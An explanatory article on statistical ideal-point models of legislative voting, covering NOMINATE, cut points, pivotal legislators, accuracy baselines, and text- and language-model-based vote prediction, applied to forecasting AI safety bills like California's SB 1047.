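The model treats a roll call as a choice between two policies, Y if the bill passes and N if it fails. Both are points on the same line as the legislator's ideal point, x, and the legislator prefers the nearer one. For a state AI safety bill, Y might be a duty to report serious incidents, and N might be having no rules for frontier developers.

Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, measure a legislator's dislike of a policy by its squared distance from the ideal point. The advantage of passing the bill, for a legislator at x, is the dislike of N minus the dislike of Y:

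(x − N)² − (x − Y)² = 2(Y − N)x + (N² − Y²)

The x² terms cancel. What remains is a straight line in x, so two numbers are enough to describe the bill.

Legislators also respond to things that the scale leaves out, such as a local employer or a promise to a colleague. The model therefore adds random noise to the comparison. If s is the scale of the noise, the bill's two numbers are α = (N² − Y²)/s and η = 2(Y − N)/s, and the probability of a yes vote is

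P(yea) = σ(α + xη), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The logistic function σ turns any number t into a probability. It gives 50% at t = 0, 88% at t = 2 and 12% at t = −2. Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020) use this form in *Text-Based Ideal Points* and call α the bill's popularity and η its polarity. A high α makes everyone more likely to vote yes. Support rises toward the right of the scale if η is positive and toward the left if it is negative. If η is near zero, a legislator's position on the scale does little to predict the vote.

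A legislator at the cut point is equally likely to vote either way. This happens when α + xη = 0, so the cut point is x = −α/η. Substituting the definitions of α and η gives (Y + N)/2, the midpoint between the two policies, as expected if legislators choose the nearer one.

Papers write the same model with different signs. Clinton and colleagues subtract α instead of adding it, which makes the cut point α/η. Copying bill parameters from one paper into another's formula can reverse every predicted vote.

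### Five legislators and one bill

Suppose a bill would move policy from N = 1.3 to Y = −0.7, and the noise has scale s = 2. Then α = 0.6 and η = −2, and the cut point is 0.3. Legislators to the left of 0.3 will probably vote yes. Now suppose the sponsor softens the bill so that Y is −0.1. Then α = 0.84 and η = −1.4, and the cut point moves right to 0.6.

| Legislator | Ideal point | Chance of a yes vote, original bill | Chance of a yes vote, softened bill |
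|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | 95% | 93% |
| B | −0.4 | 80% | 80% |
| C | 0.1 | 60% | 67% |
| D | 0.5 | 40% | 53% |
| E | 1.3 | 12% | 27% |

Softening the bill increases support from C, D and E but slightly reduces it from A, who gains less from the smaller change. This is roughly the logic of following SB 1047 with the milder SB 53.

For the original bill, the most likely line-up under the model is that A, B and C vote yes and the bill passes 3 to 2. If the five decide independently, that exact line-up has only a 24% chance, but the bill has a 67% chance of getting at least three votes because several other line-ups also produce a majority. The softened bill has a 78% chance of getting at least three votes.

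### How the model learns the numbers

Nobody observes x, α or η directly. Clinton and colleagues explain that if the bill parameters were known, one could estimate each legislator's ideal point by regression, the ordinary statistical method for fitting a line, and could estimate the bill parameters the same way if the ideal points were known. The computer starts from arbitrary values and alternates between these two steps thousands of times.

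The method is Bayesian. It starts with a vague guess about each unknown and updates the guess with the votes, which gives a range of plausible positions for each legislator. Even the simplest version of the model has 1,168 unknowns for the Senate of 1997–98, which had 100 members and 534 non-unanimous roll calls.

Votes alone do not determine the scale. Moving every legislator and every bill one unit to the right would leave all the probabilities unchanged, as would swapping left and right. Researchers therefore set the scale by convention, for instance by placing a well-known liberal at −1 and a well-known conservative at +1, or by setting the average to zero and the standard deviation to one. To interpret an ideal point of 0.5, one must know which convention the researchers used.

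### NOMINATE

The best-known scores come from NOMINATE, which political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. Its current version, DW-NOMINATE, covers every Congress and puts members who served decades apart on a common scale. According to Voteview's *About the project*, the University of California, Los Angeles hosts the scores, and Voteview's *Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data* adds new votes as members cast them.

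NOMINATE differs from the Bayesian model mainly in how a legislator's satisfaction falls with distance from a policy. It uses a bell curve, which is steep at moderate distances and flat far away. A legislator at the far end of the scale may therefore be almost indifferent between two distant policies, whereas the squared-distance rule would give the same legislator the strongest preference in the chamber. NOMINATE also estimates a single best-fitting set of positions instead of a range, so its measures of uncertainty are rougher.

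The two methods give most members similar ideal points. When Clinton and colleagues applied both to the House of 1999–2000, the estimates had a correlation of 0.996. The differences were mainly among the most liberal Democrats, whom the Bayesian model separated better because it included more of the lopsided votes.

### Comparing legislators in different states

Legislators in different states vote on different bills, so models fitted separately to California's and New York's roll calls produce unrelated scales. A score of 0.5 could belong to a conservative in one state and a centrist in the other.

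Shor, Berry and McCarty (2007), in *A Bridge to Somewhere*, connected state and congressional scales through people who had served in a state legislature and later in Congress. If these people vote by the same principles in both places, their two records show how the state's scale lines up with that of Congress. But few legislators make that move, and those who do may vote by different principles once in Congress.

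Shor and McCarty (2011), in *The Ideological Mapping of American Legislatures*, used a survey to place legislators from every state on one scale. The nonprofit Project Vote Smart had asked candidates across the country the same policy questions, so their answers could be compared as if they had all voted on the same bills. Using respondents who also had a voting record, Shor and McCarty ran a regression to estimate how to convert a state's roll-call scores to the common scale. For example, if the conversion were to multiply by 0.8 and add 0.4, a state score of 0.5 would become 0.8. The same conversion works for colleagues who never answered the survey.

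The appendix to Shor and McCarty's *Two Decades of Polarization in American State Legislatures* (2022) shows that the number of respondents differs between states, and conversion to the common scale is less certain where there are few. A forecaster can use this scale to compare Democrats in a state considering a frontier-safety bill with those who passed one in California. But the scores describe general left-right positions, so two legislators with the same score may disagree about AI.

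### Finding the pivotal legislator

With everyone on one scale, a forecaster can in principle find the pivotal legislator by sorting the members from most to least likely to support the bill and counting down to the number of votes it needs. If that member falls on the yes side of the cut point, the model predicts that the vote will succeed.

The table applies this to a bill whose support starts on the left, in the Senate that will meet from January 2027 with 56 Democrats. It assumes that all 100 senators vote and that every Democrat is to the left of every Republican.

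| Decision | Votes needed | Pivotal senator |
|---|---|---|
| Final passage | 51 | 51st from the left, a Democrat |
| Ending a filibuster | 60 | 60th from the left, the fourth Republican |
| Overriding a veto | 67 | 67th from the left, the eleventh Republican |

With the vice president's support, 50 Senate votes are enough for passage. For a bill whose support starts on the right, the count runs from right to left. In the House, if all 435 members vote, the pivotal members are the 218th for a simple majority and the 290th for a veto override.

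Identifying the pivotal senator is harder than locating the pivot on the ideal-point scale. Clinton and colleagues drew many plausible sets of ideal points for the Senate of 1999–2000 and recorded who occupied each pivotal position. Susan Collins was the median senator in 98% of the draws. But 13 Republicans had some chance of being the sixtieth senator from the left, led by Ted Stevens at 41% and John Warner at 26%. For the veto override, 22 senators had a noticeable chance of being pivotal, and none had more than 12%. The model located these pivots quite precisely, but several senators were too close together to rank. A lobbyist who focuses on a single senator as the likely sixtieth may therefore choose the wrong one.

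The pivot's chance of voting yes also differs from the bill's chance of passing. If the softened bill in the five-member example needed four votes, the pivot would be D, who has a 53% chance of voting yes. The bill would have only a 39% chance of passing, because any of the four expected supporters could vote no, and E would probably not replace the lost vote.

### When the scores misplace a member

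Ideal-point models assume that members vote for the policy they prefer. *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (Fowler and Lewis 2026) examines votes that break this assumption. Members of the Squad, a group of progressive House Democrats, sometimes voted against their own party's bills because the bills did not go far enough. A standard model cannot distinguish these votes from conservative opposition, so it ranked the six members between the 56th and the 187th most liberal in the 2021–22 House.

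Fowler and Lewis added protest as a second explanation for a no vote. When at least 90% of the majority party votes yes, their model gives each member of that party their own probability of voting no in protest, regardless of the bill's content. With that change, the six ranked among the seven most liberal members of the House. *ℓ₀-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025) got a similar correction by letting the model set aside individual votes that clash with the rest of a member's record.

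Fowler and Lewis estimate that fewer than one in 500 votes is a protest vote, and protest votes changed the result of only two House votes between 1889 and 2022. A forecaster who cares only about passage can mostly ignore their effect on the roll calls where they occur. But they can lead the model to score a progressive as a moderate, which makes its forecasts less accurate when she later votes sincerely on another bill.

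Scores can also go out of date. In 2001 Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party, which gave Democrats control of the Senate and made Tom Daschle majority leader. Clinton and colleagues estimated ideal points separately for the votes before and after the switch. Daschle went from about the 10th most liberal senator to the 41st. He may have moderated, or a majority leader may face different votes from a minority leader. Either way, his earlier score would have been a poor guide to his later votes. Scores from before January 2027 may also be poor guides for members whose roles change then. Newly elected members have no congressional votes to score.

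### Why 90% accuracy can mean little

The one-dimensional model of Clinton and colleagues correctly classified 89.9% of individual votes in the House of 1999–2000. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.2% for a standard two-dimensional Bayesian model in the House of 2023–24. *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data* (Leibon, Pauls and colleagues, 2011) reports that NOMINATE correctly classifies more than 80% of votes over the whole history of Congress.

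Such figures depend heavily on how close the votes were. The usual baseline is to predict that every member votes with the winning side, so its errors are the votes cast by the losing side. Proportional reduction in error is the share of those errors that a model removes:

PRE = (baseline errors − model errors) / baseline errors

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the baseline scores 0. The table shows how a model that is right about 90 out of 100 members scores on different roll calls.

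| Result of the vote | Baseline errors | Model errors | PRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 50 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 64 to 36 | 36 | 10 | 0.72 |
| 85 to 15 | 15 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 95 to 5 | 5 | 10 | −1.00 |

The third row is close to normal for votes on whole bills. *Predicting Legislative Roll Calls from Text* (Gerrish and Blei, 2011) covers 4,447 bills and resolutions from 1997 to 2011, and 85% of the votes on them were yes.

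To score many roll calls together, researchers add up the errors before dividing. For the model with 94.2% accuracy, Lee and colleagues report an aggregate PRE of 0.839, which means it made about 84% fewer errors than the baseline. The model was wrong 5.8% of the time, so the baseline must have been wrong about 36% of the time and right about 64%. This baseline is much lower than 85% because their data left out lopsided votes.

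A stricter baseline predicts that each member votes with the majority of their own party. It can never do worse than the first baseline, because it makes the best single guess for each party. Its accuracy depends on how often members vote with their party. Voteview's *Party Unity Scores* measure this only for votes on which the two parties' majorities oppose each other. A party baseline of around 90% seems plausible for the polarized House of 2023–24. The model would then remove 42% of the baseline's errors, compared with 84% for the first baseline. If the party baseline were 93%, the model would remove only 17%.

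Lee and colleagues note that the most conservative Democrat in that House was still to the left of the most moderate Republican. When the parties don't overlap on a one-dimensional scale, any cut point between them predicts a party-line vote, which a forecaster could also predict from a list of members and their parties. The model is more useful than that list when the cut point falls inside a party, and AI bills often divide both parties.

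High accuracy is also weak evidence that members' preferences fall along a single dimension. In *Polarization and Ideology*, Aldrich and Sparks (2014) simulated legislatures with different kinds of preferences and found that party polarization alone can make voting look simpler than the preferences behind it. Clinton and colleagues point out that pressure from party leaders also makes members of a party vote alike, which the model counts as ideology. If leaders let members vote freely on an AI bill, each party could split much more than the ideal points suggest.

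Lee and colleagues also tested the models on a random 20% of individual votes that they had left out of the fitting, and the standard model had a Brier score of 0.046. However, the fitting data still included most other members' votes on the same roll call, which a forecaster does not have before the vote takes place.

### From members to passage

Predicting whether a bill passes can be easier than predicting every member's vote, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Community Structure in the United States House of Representatives* reconstructed 87.6% of individual votes in the House of 1989–90 from a simplified summary of the voting record. It got between 848 and 867 of the 879 outcomes right (96% to 99%), depending on how it treated absences and counted votes. This was again a reconstruction of past votes.

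Errors cancel only if members' decisions are largely independent. Suppose a bill needs 60 votes and has 46 certain supporters, and another 20 members each have a 50% chance of voting yes. The expected total is 56, and the bill passes only if at least 14 of the 20 vote yes. If they decide independently, the chance of that is about 6%.

But the 20 may be waiting for the same thing, such as the president's position or the outcome of talks with AI companies. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely, and that good news would raise each member's chance of voting yes to 70% while bad news would lower it to 30%. Each member still has a 50% chance overall. The chance of getting at least 14 yes votes is 61% after good news and close to zero after bad news. The bill's chance of passing is the average of the two, about 30%, which is about five times as high as before.

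| How the 20 undecided members vote | 46 certain supporters | 54 certain supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at 50% each | 6% | 98% |
| All at 30% or all at 70% | 30% | 79% |
| All the same way | 50% | 50% |

The right-hand column shows the opposite effect. With 54 certain supporters, the bill needs only six of the 20 and looks almost sure to pass if they decide independently, but its chance of passing falls the more they move together. In both columns, wrongly assuming independence makes the forecaster overconfident.

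A good model should therefore include the shared uncertainty, and the easiest way is simulation. The computer draws one plausible pair of values for α and η, calculates each member's probability of voting yes, draws a vote for each member and counts the yes votes. It repeats this thousands of times, and the forecast probability of passage is the share of runs in which the yes votes reach the threshold. Because all members share the same α and η in each run, an error in either one affects many votes at once. A forecaster can also add a separate random shift for each party to allow for a late decision by its leaders.

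An error in estimating α can change the forecast a lot. In the five-member example, the original bill has a 67% chance of getting three votes at the estimated α. The chance is 31% if the true α is one unit lower and 92% if it is one unit higher.

Members who want to protest without defeating their party's bill may also watch the count and adjust their votes to it, in which case their votes, unlike coin flips, aren't independent. In May 2021 the House passed a bill to fund Capitol security by 213 votes to 212. Seo and colleagues describe how three members of the Squad voted no and three voted "present", which counts for neither side. If the last three had also voted no, the bill would have failed by 213 to 215.

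### A new bill has no cut point

The most serious limit for a forecaster is that α and η are estimated from votes on the bill itself. Voteview's *Data* page on congressional votes lists a midpoint, NOMINATE's version of the cut point, for each past roll call, but a bill that nobody has voted on has no midpoint. Gerrish and Blei conclude that standard ideal-point models can fill in missing votes but cannot predict votes on future legislation.

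If α and η are unknown and equally likely to be positive or negative, as Vafa and colleagues initially assume, the probability of a yes vote averages exactly 50% for every member, whatever their ideal point. Decades of roll calls can therefore show that one senator is far to the left of another without showing which of them will support a new AI bill.

A forecaster has to get α and η from another source. A recorded committee vote on the same bill gives a rough estimate, as do public commitments from a few members at different points on the scale. The forecaster can also use the parameters of a similar bill from an earlier session, or predict them from the new bill's text.

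Estimating votes from past bills runs into the gatekeeping problem again, because roll calls exist only for bills that leaders allowed to the floor. *Semantic Scaling* (2024) cites the political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, who argue that the majority party limits defections mainly by choosing what comes to a vote. The record therefore contains few votes on questions that split the majority party, so for a bill that divides both parties, there are few similar bills in the data.

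The Senate's 99–1 vote on the AI moratorium has no effect on any senator's NOMINATE score, because NOMINATE leaves out roll calls on which the losing side has less than 2.5% of the votes. A model that included the vote could distinguish one senator from the other 99, but it would provide almost no information about how those 99 would divide on a closer question.

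## Predicting votes on a bill that has never been voted on

A model can estimate a new bill's popularity α and polarity η from its text, before anyone has voted on it. Bills with similar wording often attract similar supporters, so the model can learn from past bills which words went with which values of α and η.

### From words to votes

Gerrish and Blei predicted votes from text in four steps:

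1. Fit an ordinary ideal-point model to past votes. This gives an ideal point for every legislator, and α and η for every past bill.
2. Count the phrases in each past bill. Gerrish and Blei used phrases of one to five words and kept 4,743 of them after dropping very rare and very common ones.
3. Use regression to give each phrase two weights, one for its effect on α and one for its effect on η.
4. Add up the weights of the phrases in the new bill to get its predicted α and η. The usual formula, σ(α + xη), then gives the probability of a yes vote from a legislator at x.

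The third step can easily go wrong because each two-year Congress supplied about 740 bills on average, far fewer than the number of phrases. Ordinary regression could fit past votes perfectly by giving weight to phrases that matched them only by coincidence. Gerrish and Blei therefore used a form of regression that penalizes large weights, so a phrase keeps a large weight only if it clearly helps to explain the votes.

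Another version of the model replaces the phrases with 64 topics. A topic is a group of words that tend to appear together, and each bill is a mixture of topics, such as 70% health and 30% taxes. The model learns the topics and their effect on votes together, so the topics it finds tend to be ones that help explain how legislators voted.

Gerrish and Blei tested the models with six-fold cross-validation within each Congress, hiding every vote on one-sixth of the bills at a time. Always guessing "yes" was right for 85% of votes, compared with 90% for the phrase model and 89% for the topic model. A version that set most phrase weights to exactly zero was right for 82%, worse than always guessing "yes".

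The best model removed a third of the baseline's errors. A second test was closer to real forecasting, because the models learned from the first months of a Congress and predicted the next three. Accuracy fell to 88.1% for the phrase model and 87.0% for the topic model. If guessing "yes" was still right 85% of the time, the phrase model removed only about a fifth of the baseline's errors.

### Adding sponsors and donors

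Phrase counts treat "car" and "automobile" as unrelated. Word embeddings, such as Nay's word2vec, avoid this by giving words of similar meaning similar numbers. *An Embedding Model for Predicting Roll-Call Votes* (Kraft, Jain and Rush, 2016) used them to place bills and legislators in a space with several dimensions. *Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) tested this model on House votes from the Congresses of 2021–2024. The model was right 80.9% to 86.1% of the time, depending on how much of the voting record it could learn from. The paper does not report how often guessing "yes" on every vote would have been right, so these figures don't show how much the embeddings helped.

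A bill's wording may not reveal which party wrote it. Two bills on border security can share most of their vocabulary and still divide the parties in opposite ways. *Party Matters* (Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman, 2018) therefore combines the text with attributes of the bill's author.

*Measuring the Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting* (Lalisse, 2022) shows how much a sponsor's party can matter. It uses votes on final passage from 2013 to 2021. A neural network turned each bill's title and official summary into 25 numbers. Another 25 numbers summarized who had financed each legislator's campaigns, based on 17,002 donors and about $3 billion in contributions. Lalisse trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on different combinations of this information and tested it on bills held out of training, 10% at a time.

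| Information used | House | Senate | Both chambers | Both, with a whole Congress hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always "yes") | 59.9% | 77.2% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Bill text | 59.9% | 76.7% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Text and voter's party | 81.6% | 70.0% | 81.2% | 71.3% |
| Voter's party and sponsor's party | 92.6% | 64.6% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Text and both parties | 92.4% | 71.9% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
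| Text, sponsor's party and donors | 93.2% | 86.3% | 93.0% | 92.3% |

In the House, a forecaster who knows only the voting member's party and the sponsor's party does almost as well as the best model. The neural network, donor records and forest of decision trees together add 0.6 percentage points. A House model that scores 92% may therefore have learned little more than that members support bills from their own party.

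In the Senate, the party rule does worse than always guessing "yes", because senators often vote for the other party's bills. The averages imply that only about 3% of the votes came from the Senate, so this failure barely affects the combined column. The donor model made 40% fewer errors in the Senate than always guessing "yes", but only 19% fewer when Lalisse held out a whole Congress.

Lalisse's test doesn't show that money has an independent effect, which is how he interprets the gain. The donor numbers nearly identify each legislator, whereas party has only three values. A model can therefore use the donor numbers to learn that a particular senator often votes with the other side, whatever the reason. A fairer test would give the comparison model each senator's ideal point. The donor totals also cover the whole period, so a prediction for a 2013 vote can draw on contributions made years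 later, which a forecaster in 2013 couldn't have known about.

### Does ideology predict anything?

*Policy and the structure of roll call voting in the US house*, by de Marchi, Dorsey and Ensley (2020), seems to undermine the ideal-point approach. It covers final-passage votes in the House from 2009 to 2014. The researchers sorted bills into topics and tested which facts helped predict votes not used to fit the model. Topics and committees helped, but member ideology did not. In a summary for Cambridge University Press, *Policy and the Dimensionality of Congressional Roll Call Voting*, they say they used up to 50 topics and concentrated on minority-party members, who face less pressure from leaders over these votes. They conclude that a single left-right line cannot describe competition in Congress.

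The finding about prediction is believable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A member's ideology score is the same for every bill in a Congress, so it cannot by itself explain why she votes for one bill and against another.

In a hypothetical legislature, every member of the minority party votes for ten bills on veterans' benefits and against ten tax increases. A rule that uses only a member's ideology predicts the same vote from that member on all 20 bills, so it gets half of them right, while a rule that uses only the topic gets them all right. A left-right model still fits these votes perfectly because its cut point can differ from bill to bill. It falls between the parties on the tax bills and beyond the last member on the veterans' bills, which puts everyone on the same side.

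In Lalisse's results, bill text without any information about the member predicted votes no better than always guessing "yes". De Marchi and colleagues avoided this problem by concentrating on members of the minority party, which amounts to giving the model the member's party. A forecast needs information about both the bill and the member, and Gerrish and Blei's method combines the two.

To show that a single left-right line is not enough, researchers have to find members whose order on it changes from one subject to another. For example, a senator might be to the right of a colleague on taxes but to the left of him on technology. Issue-adjusted ideal points are designed to measure these changes.

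Finding out what kind of bill it is and who backs it will usually improve a forecast more than making each member's ideology score more precise.

### Asking a language model to play the legislator

A large language model can predict votes without a regression. The forecaster describes a legislator and a bill and asks the model how the legislator would vote. Li and colleagues built a system of this kind, Political Actor Agent, for 432 members of the House. Each member's profile contains biographical details, facts about the district, bills the member sponsored and 20 past votes. The model assesses the bill against what the member thinks is right, what the district wants and what party leaders want. It predicts the leaders' votes first and uses those predictions to predict how other members will vote.

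With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the system correctly predicted 91.3% to 92.1% of votes in three test sets, all from after the votes used for the profiles. With Meta's Llama 3 70B, it correctly predicted 85.7% to 87.7%. The best earlier method scored 86.5% when trained on a fifth of the votes and 91.7% when trained on three-fifths. GPT-4o-mini's advantage was therefore large only when there were few past votes to learn from, as is usual for a newly elected member.

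Li and colleagues give no score for always guessing "yes" or for the party rule, and they don't break down errors by party. Lalisse's party rule reached 92.6% in the House on an earlier set of votes, so the system's 92% could reflect little more than party-line voting. The worked example from Li and colleagues is a bill for a coin to mark the Marine Corps' 250th anniversary, which is weak evidence of how the system would handle a difficult vote.

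GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 83.4% without the past votes and to 83.6% without the sponsorship record, but only to 90.9% without the facts about the district. When the profile included every past vote in the training data instead of 20, accuracy declined as the list grew.

### The European Parliament

A test in a legislature with more than two parties shows the errors more clearly. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) used 27,770 votes by 710 members on 47 proposals from 2024. They gave Llama 3.1 70B each member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and political group. To describe each proposal, they supplied the speeches that the groups' representatives gave before the vote, with names and parties removed. The model then chose "for", "against" or "abstain".

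Kreutner and colleagues report a weighted F1 score instead of accuracy. For each of the three choices (for, against or abstain), F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that choice that were right with the share of actual votes for that choice that it predicted correctly. The weighted score averages the three F1 scores according to how common each choice was, and a perfect score is 1. Always guessing "for" was right for about 77% of votes but scored only 0.666, because it misses every vote against and every abstention. The language model scored 0.793.

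| Political group | Always "for" | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.521 | 0.711 |
| Greens | 0.768 | 0.867 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.909 | 0.924 |
| Renew (liberal) | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| European People's Party (center-right) | 0.762 | 0.804 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0.283 | 0.592 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.135 | 0.529 |
| Members outside any group | 0.413 | 0.596 |

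The model predicts centrist and progressive groups best and groups at the political edges worst, as Kreutner and colleagues emphasize. But it improved on the baseline most for the far right, where its score was lowest, and not at all for Renew, whose members nearly always vote "for". A high score for a group may therefore only mean that its members are easy to predict.

The model almost never predicted an abstention, and it predicted too many votes in favor. Its own leanings may be part of the reason, since it supported 43 of the 47 proposals when it had no member to imitate. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) studies such leanings by comparing models' own votes on thousands of Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions with the parties' votes. The comparison shows which parties a model resembles, but it doesn't measure how well the model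 predicts their votes.

Much of the success in the European test came from the speeches. A simple alternative, which predicted each group's vote from whether its speech was positive, scored up to 0.762. It used information about which group each speaker belonged to, which the language model didn't have. Such speeches come just before a vote, so a forecaster working months earlier would have to use press releases or committee statements, and the test doesn't show how well those work.

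The EU's AI Act was one of the 47 proposals. The model predicted the majority position of six of the seven groups, missing only Identity and Democracy, which voted in favor. Guessing that every group would vote in favor would also have got six right, with the Left as the only miss.

### Simulating a whole legislature

Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026), in *PoliticalSim*, go further and simulate committees, budget negotiations, lobbying and a final vote. They used four open-weight language models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, and 100 invented bills. No legislature has voted on these bills, so the simulated votes can't be checked against real ones. They compared only the simulated elections with real ones, and the best model correctly predicted the largest party in two of seven countries.

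The simulated legislatures also seem to pass far too many bills to serve as a guide to Congress. Committees stopped between 2% and 28% of bills, and between 52% and 90% became law. In Congress, about 87% of bills never reach the floor. Part of the gap may arise because some simulations are set in parliamentary countries where governments get most of their bills through. But the simulation also has a committee decide on every bill, while a real committee chair can ignore a bill.

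The direction of some effects depended on the language model. Party discipline raised the share of bills enacted by 20 percentage points with Google's Gemma model and lowered it by 12 with Alibaba's Qwen. A forecaster could use this kind of simulation to list ways a bill might fail, but should not treat the simulated passage rate as a probability.

### When the answer is already in the training data

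Language models are trained on text that includes news stories and voting records. If a model's training data cover the vote it is asked to predict, it may recall the result instead of forecasting it. This is called leakage, and it can make a poor forecaster look excellent. For example, a model trained in 2026 could easily give the 99 to 1 vote by which the Senate removed the AI moratorium in July 2025, though very few people would have predicted that count a week earlier.

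Li and colleagues tested for leakage by replacing legislators' names and bill numbers with random numbers. Accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.8%. When they swapped names between legislators with different views, it fell to 90.1%. This is some evidence that the model relied on the profiles, but it isn't conclusive, because a birthplace, career history and committee seats can identify a member without a name, and a bill's text can identify it without its number. Arranging the votes by date doesn't solve the problem either, because the language model may have learned from text written after the test votes.

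The better remedy is to test a model only on votes held after its training data ends. Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama because its developer gives a cutoff before the earliest vote they tested, which was on 16 January 2024. They acknowledge that they could not check the cutoff themselves, and that the training data may have covered similar proposals. For example, Parliament had already voted on an earlier version of the AI Act in June 2023, so the data could have included the groups' positions.

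Other inputs can leak too, so the test for every input is whether a forecaster could have had it before the vote. Li and colleagues took their biographies from the March 2024 version of Wikipedia, so a biography may describe events after a vote. *Neural Ideal Point Estimation Network* (Song, Lee and Moon, 2018) predicted each legislator's vote partly from colleagues' votes on the same bill, which no forecaster has in advance.

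The models available in late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1, so the published scores may understate what is now possible. But a fair test can only use votes held after a model's training data end, and there are fewer of those for newer models. AI safety bills rarely reach a floor vote, so there may be only a handful of usable votes. The most reliable evidence would come from forecasts recorded before the votes.

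### Why random tests flatter a model

Randomly splitting one Congress's bills into training and test sets overstates how well a model predicts votes on new bills, even if the model uses no news. Many test bills closely resemble a training bill, such as an earlier version of the same proposal or another bill from the same package. The training data includes members' votes on the similar bill, so the model can predict votes on the test bill just by matching the wording.

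In Lalisse's tests, a model given the bill's text and the voter's party was 81.2% accurate when he hid random bills from it but 71.3% accurate when he hid a whole Congress. Control of the House changed in 2019, so a subject that had signaled a Republican bill could signal a Democratic one afterward. Adding the sponsor's party almost eliminated the drop. Predicting votes in a hidden Congress is still easier than forecasting, because the model could learn from later Congresses.

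Holding a whole Congress out of the training data still doesn't test how well a model predicts votes on new subjects, since most subjects return every two years. Suppose 95% of the test votes concern familiar subjects, and the model predicts 92% of those correctly but only 70% of those on new subjects. Its overall accuracy is about 91%, but the relevant figure for a bill on a new subject, such as AI safety, is 70%.

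A more useful test would remove every bill on one subject, such as cryptocurrency or online privacy, from the training data and then have the model predict the votes on those bills. Repeating this for several subjects that were once new would show how much accuracy a model loses on a new subject.

### An AI bill in a model that has hardly seen one

Gerrish and Blei dropped any phrase that appeared in fewer than 0.2% of their 4,447 bills, so a phrase had to appear in at least nine bills to be kept. If "frontier model" appeared in only eight, it would be dropped, and the model would predict votes on those bills from their more common phrases.

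Familiar phrases in a new bill can mislead the model. In a hypothetical example, the average past bill has α = 1.7, which gives a legislator at zero an 85% chance of voting yes. A new AI bill contains three phrases that also appeared in past bills. "Civil penalty" lowers η by 0.8, because past bills with penalties for companies appealed to the left. "National security" raises it by 0.5 and "preempts state law" by 0.6. The total is 0.3, so the predicted chance of a yes vote is 80% for a legislator at −1 and 88% for one at +1. The model forecasts a broad consensus because the effects mostly cancel out. But the bill might lose votes on the right because of the penalties and on the left because of preemption.

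A model that counts phrases can also miss small changes in wording that matter. Lori Trahan's proposed revision of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, for example, would barely change the phrase counts despite its large effect on state laws. A language model that reads the whole clause is more likely to detect the change, and it will also have more information about the politics of AI from the news. But 20 past votes chosen at random will rarely include one on AI, so a forecaster should probably add the member's statements on AI and votes on related subjects such as privacy or preemption, although none of these studies tested that.

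The form of the vote also matters. If Congress puts a few pages on AI into a thousand-page defense bill, a prediction based on the text will mostly reflect defense policy. Gerrish and Blei left out votes on amendments, as did Lalisse, but the most important federal roll call on AI so far, the removal of the moratorium, was a vote on an amendment.

Even for a scheduled vote on an AI bill, the predicted α and η therefore need wide margins of error. In a chamber of 100 members, all at zero on the scale, an α of 1.7 makes a majority almost certain. If α is instead equally likely to be −0.3 or 3.7, the chance of a majority falls to about 53%.

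## Why AI bills can defeat a left-right model

All the models so far place legislators on one line and assume that support for a bill rises steadily from one end to the other. An AI bill can break that assumption in three ways. Nearly everyone may vote the same way, so positions on the line make no difference. Members may divide over something unrelated to left and right, such as how far they trust technology companies. Or the far left and the far right may vote together against the center. Political scientists have a method for each pattern, but these methods need very different amounts of data, and few chambers have held many votes on AI.

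### Near-unanimous votes

The California Assembly voted on at least four AI bills on 28 August 2024, according to its *Assembly Journal* (2024). SB 1047 passed 48 to 16. No member voted against the other three, which were SB 942 on labeling AI-generated content (73 to 0), SB 892 on the AI systems that state agencies buy (75 to 0) and SB 926 on sexually explicit deepfakes (75 to 0).

In an ideal-point model, bills like these have a popularity α so high that the polarity η hardly affects the predicted votes. With α = 5, a legislator at +1 has a 98.9% chance of voting yes if η is −0.5 and a 99.6% chance if η is +0.5. From seventy-odd yes votes, a forecaster can learn that the bill is popular, but not whether it appeals more to the left or to the right.

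One vote provides η²p(1 − p) of Fisher information about a legislator's position, where p is the chance of a yes vote. Suppose legislators' positions have a standard deviation of 1, bills have η = 2, and a forecaster wants to estimate a member's position with a standard error of 0.3. This takes about 11 votes if the member has a 50% chance of voting yes on each, but about 280 if the chance is 99%.

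A lopsided vote can also give a false idea of how safe a bill is. Open States' *SB 1047* (2024) lists every vote on the bill:

| Date in 2024 | Who voted | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy Committee | 8 | 0 |
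| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

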